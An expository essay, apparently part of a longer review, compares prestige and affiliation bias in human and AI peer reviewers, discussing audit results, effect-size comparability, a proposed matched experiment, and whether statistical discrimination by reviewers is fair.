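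They then had five AI models rate 600 of the same submissions, with the author described either as a less established researcher or as a well-known one with more than 100,000 citations. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave the well-known author ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, with a difference of 0.5 points for Claude Opus 5. These models are much newer than those in the affiliation audits, so the response to reputation has not disappeared in newer AI reviewers. Its size is less certain, because the study gives the five-model average as 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another, apparently for the same set-up.

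The models' gap looks about three times as large as the human one, but the human reviewers had a much weaker cue. The models read an explicit statement of the author's fame, while many of the human reviewers probably never looked for the preprint. The human estimate also comes from papers that differ in more than their authors' visibility. Zhao and colleagues call it an upper bound, because authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions. The estimate could still understate the effect on reviewers who knew the authors' identities.

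### Why the effect sizes aren't comparable

The gap in decisions that a cue produces depends on how close the papers are to the acceptance threshold. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, Inoua's name raised the rejection rate from 48.2 to 65.4 percent, which in the threshold model equals a drop in perceived quality of 0.44 standard deviations. In Howell and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini rejected only 6.7 percent of papers. If every paper were equally far from the threshold, the same drop in perceived quality would raise that rate to about 14.5 percent, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 17.

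Comparing scores instead of decisions has a different problem, because people and models use the scale differently. Papers that ICLR's human reviewers rated 2.7 on average received 4.3 to 5.6 from Zhao and colleagues' models, and papers that the humans rated 6.4 received 5.7 to 6.5. Half a point is therefore a much larger share of the difference between a weak paper and a strong one for the models than for the humans.

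Researchers often put gaps on a common scale by dividing them by the standard deviation of the scores, but this can also mislead. Suppose human reviewers' scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a model's repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A gap of 0.1 points would be 0.07 standard deviations for the human reviewers and 0.2 for the model, although the author loses the same number of points in both cases.

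A finding of "no effect" in human reviewers also doesn't mean that they are less biased than a model. Nielsen and colleagues' results are consistent with a difference of up to about 1.8 percent of their scale, which is larger than many of the affiliation gaps found in AI reviewers.

Finally, human reviewers can decline a paper. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, 38.5 percent of those who answered an invitation naming Smith agreed to review, compared with 28.5 percent for Inoua. Those who agreed knowing that Inoua was the author were also milder than those who discovered his name later, and with them his disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer significant. An AI reviewer takes whatever paper it receives, so an audit of its scores leaves out this part of human peer review.

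### A matched experiment

Howell and colleagues call for people and models to evaluate the same manuscripts. The organisers could start with unpublished papers whose authors the models can't identify, and have people and models fill in the same review form. Each person would review a given paper under one randomly chosen author line, while the models would review it under every author line. Invitations would not name the author. Either all the reviewers would know that the reviews were part of a study, or none would.

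The organisers should also plant a known error in some copies of each paper. They could then divide each gap by the points reviewers deduct for the error. If a low-prestige affiliation lowers the score by 0.1 points and the error lowers it by 1 point, the affiliation counts for a tenth as much as the error. This ratio would mean roughly the same thing for people and models, provided both notice the error.

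The human reviews would be the main expense. Suppose the organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a human gap of 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between people reviewing the same paper and 0.15 between papers' true gaps. With one reviewer per author line, the variance formula for repeated reviews gives

(0.15² + 2 × 1.5²) / (0.2/2.8)² ≈ 890 papers,

or nearly 1,800 human reviews for a single comparison. Huber and colleagues had to invite 3,299 people to get 534. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between the human and AI gaps would take only slightly more papers, because the models' scores are cheap to repeat.

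False names on real submissions would also raise ethical problems. Tomkins and colleagues ruled out lying to participants or changing a paper's chance of acceptance. Huber and colleagues avoided false names by showing reviewers only one of a paper's two real authors, and the same method could work with other papers written by a famous and an unknown researcher. The paper they used would be a poor choice now, because models may have learned who wrote it from coverage of the experiment.

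### Prejudice and statistical discrimination

Even a well-measured gap can have more than one explanation. One is prejudice, which means treating a group worse without expecting its work to be worse, as when a referee marks a paper down out of dislike for small colleges. Another is statistical discrimination, which means using group membership to guess at something the evaluator can't see. A referee does this by marking a paper down in the belief that small colleges check their data less carefully, whether or not that belief is true.

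In a simple model of statistical discrimination, the reviewer combines what the text suggests with the average for the author's group:

estimated quality = *w* × quality suggested by the text + (1 − *w*) × group average.

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the text is more informative. For two identical manuscripts, the first term is the same, so

gap = (1 − *w*) × difference between the group averages.

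If *w* is 0.8 and the reviewer believes that Harvard's papers average 5 points more than Bridgewater State's, the Harvard version scores 1 point higher. If the text revealed everything, *w* would be 1 and this gap would disappear, but a gap from prejudice would remain.

A language model can show either pattern without liking or disliking anyone, so an auditor can test for them by changing how much the reviewer knows. If a gap shrinks when the reviewer also receives the data and a report that the code runs, guessing probably caused some of it. Zhao and colleagues varied how much of the paper their models saw. The average gap between famous and little-known authors was 0.39 points with the abstract alone, and 0.32 with either the abstract and introduction or the full main text. The models therefore relied on reputation only a little less when they had more to read, though even the full text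 leaves some things hidden.

The author's name also seems to have affected how Huber and colleagues' reviewers rated even qualities they could check for themselves. They rated the paper higher under Smith's name on all six questions about it, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author spreads to everything else. A reviewer in a hurry might also rely on the name instead of checking the figures.

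### Whether identical content rules out a reasonable guess

Howell and colleagues argue that the prestige penalty in their audit can't be a reasonable use of information. The content was identical in every version, so in their view prestige "carries no incremental information about the work being evaluated".

Within the experiment, an affiliation predicted nothing about a paper's quality, because the researchers assigned affiliations at random, but GPT-4o-mini wasn't told this. Whether using the affiliation to score a paper was reasonable depends on what affiliation predicts about real submissions that look equally good on paper. A manuscript doesn't show whether the data are sound or the code runs, and a university's reputation might predict both. Comparing reviews of identical content shows that the affiliation changed the score, but it doesn't show why.

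Howell and colleagues also point out that the papers weren't competing with each other, so the model had no reason to wait for a better one from a prestigious laboratory. The model could still have used affiliation to estimate the quality of the paper under review.

Nobody seems to have measured whether prestige predicts the quality of the papers in these audits beyond what a reviewer can see from reading them. A journal could find out by scoring submissions blind, then testing the code and checking the data of every paper. If affiliation didn't predict the results of those checks after accounting for the blind score, knowing it wouldn't help a reviewer judge a paper more accurately.

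*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* offers some indirect evidence. Reviewers' ratings predicted whether a submission was eventually published about equally well whether or not the reviewers saw the authors' names. If journals favour well-known authors, ratings from reviewers who saw names should have predicted publication better. However, the ratings were noisy. Only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems, so a small difference would have been hard to detect.

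### Why an accurate guess may still be unfair

Even if prestige predicts quality, a reviewer may have no right to use it. Howell and colleagues start from a common definition of bias in peer review as a failure of impartiality. Impartiality requires reviewers to apply the same criteria in the same way to every submission. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar norm, universalism, which *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* summarises as the principle that reviewers should judge scientific claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them.

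On this view, the accuracy of the guess doesn't matter. In the example above, an author at Bridgewater State whose paper is as good as one from Harvard loses a point because of other people's papers. The loss can also compound, because publications help researchers get jobs and grants that make the next paper easier to publish. *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities in this way.

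The main objection to impartiality is that ignoring useful information lets more bad papers through. A journal can often avoid this by collecting the information directly, for example by requiring data and code from everyone. AI reviewers make the checking easier because they can run the code, as the system at AAAI-26 could, so there is less excuse for guessing from a university's name whether an analysis works. Some things remain hard to check, such as whether authors left out failed experiments, and in those cases impartiality may let more bad papers through.

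### What the synthetic CVs show

A model's guess can also be wrong. Howell and colleagues looked for signs of this in the CVs that GPT-4.1-nano invented for the authors in their audit. The model wrote five CVs for each combination of name, university and field, 8,000 in total.

The model's CVs were much stronger for academics affiliated with Harvard or Stanford. The study estimates that a low-prestige affiliation cut the odds of tenure by a factor of about 26, publications by 63 percent and citations by 74 percent. But national data show that tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the model reversed the tenure gap. It got the direction of the gender gap in tenure right but exaggerated its size. Nationally, 53.7 percent of men and 40.8 percent of women in full-time teaching posts have tenure, a gap of 13 percentage points. In the CVs the gap was 23.5 points, almost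 entirely because too few of the women had tenure.

This is evidence that the model associates prestige with success even where the facts show the opposite. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of a reviewer's guesses, because tenure doesn't measure a paper's quality. The study gives no national figures for publications or citations by type of university, and low-prestige universities tend to produce fewer of both. The model's CVs may also represent only professors, while the national data include teaching staff who aren't eligible for tenure. And because a different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the reviews, the CVs can't show what that model associates with prestige.

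A better test would ask the audited model to predict something relevant and checkable, such as the percentage of papers from each university whose code runs or whose results other researchers can reproduce. The auditor could compare the predictions with the true rates, then check whether the universities the model underestimates most are also those whose papers it marks down most.
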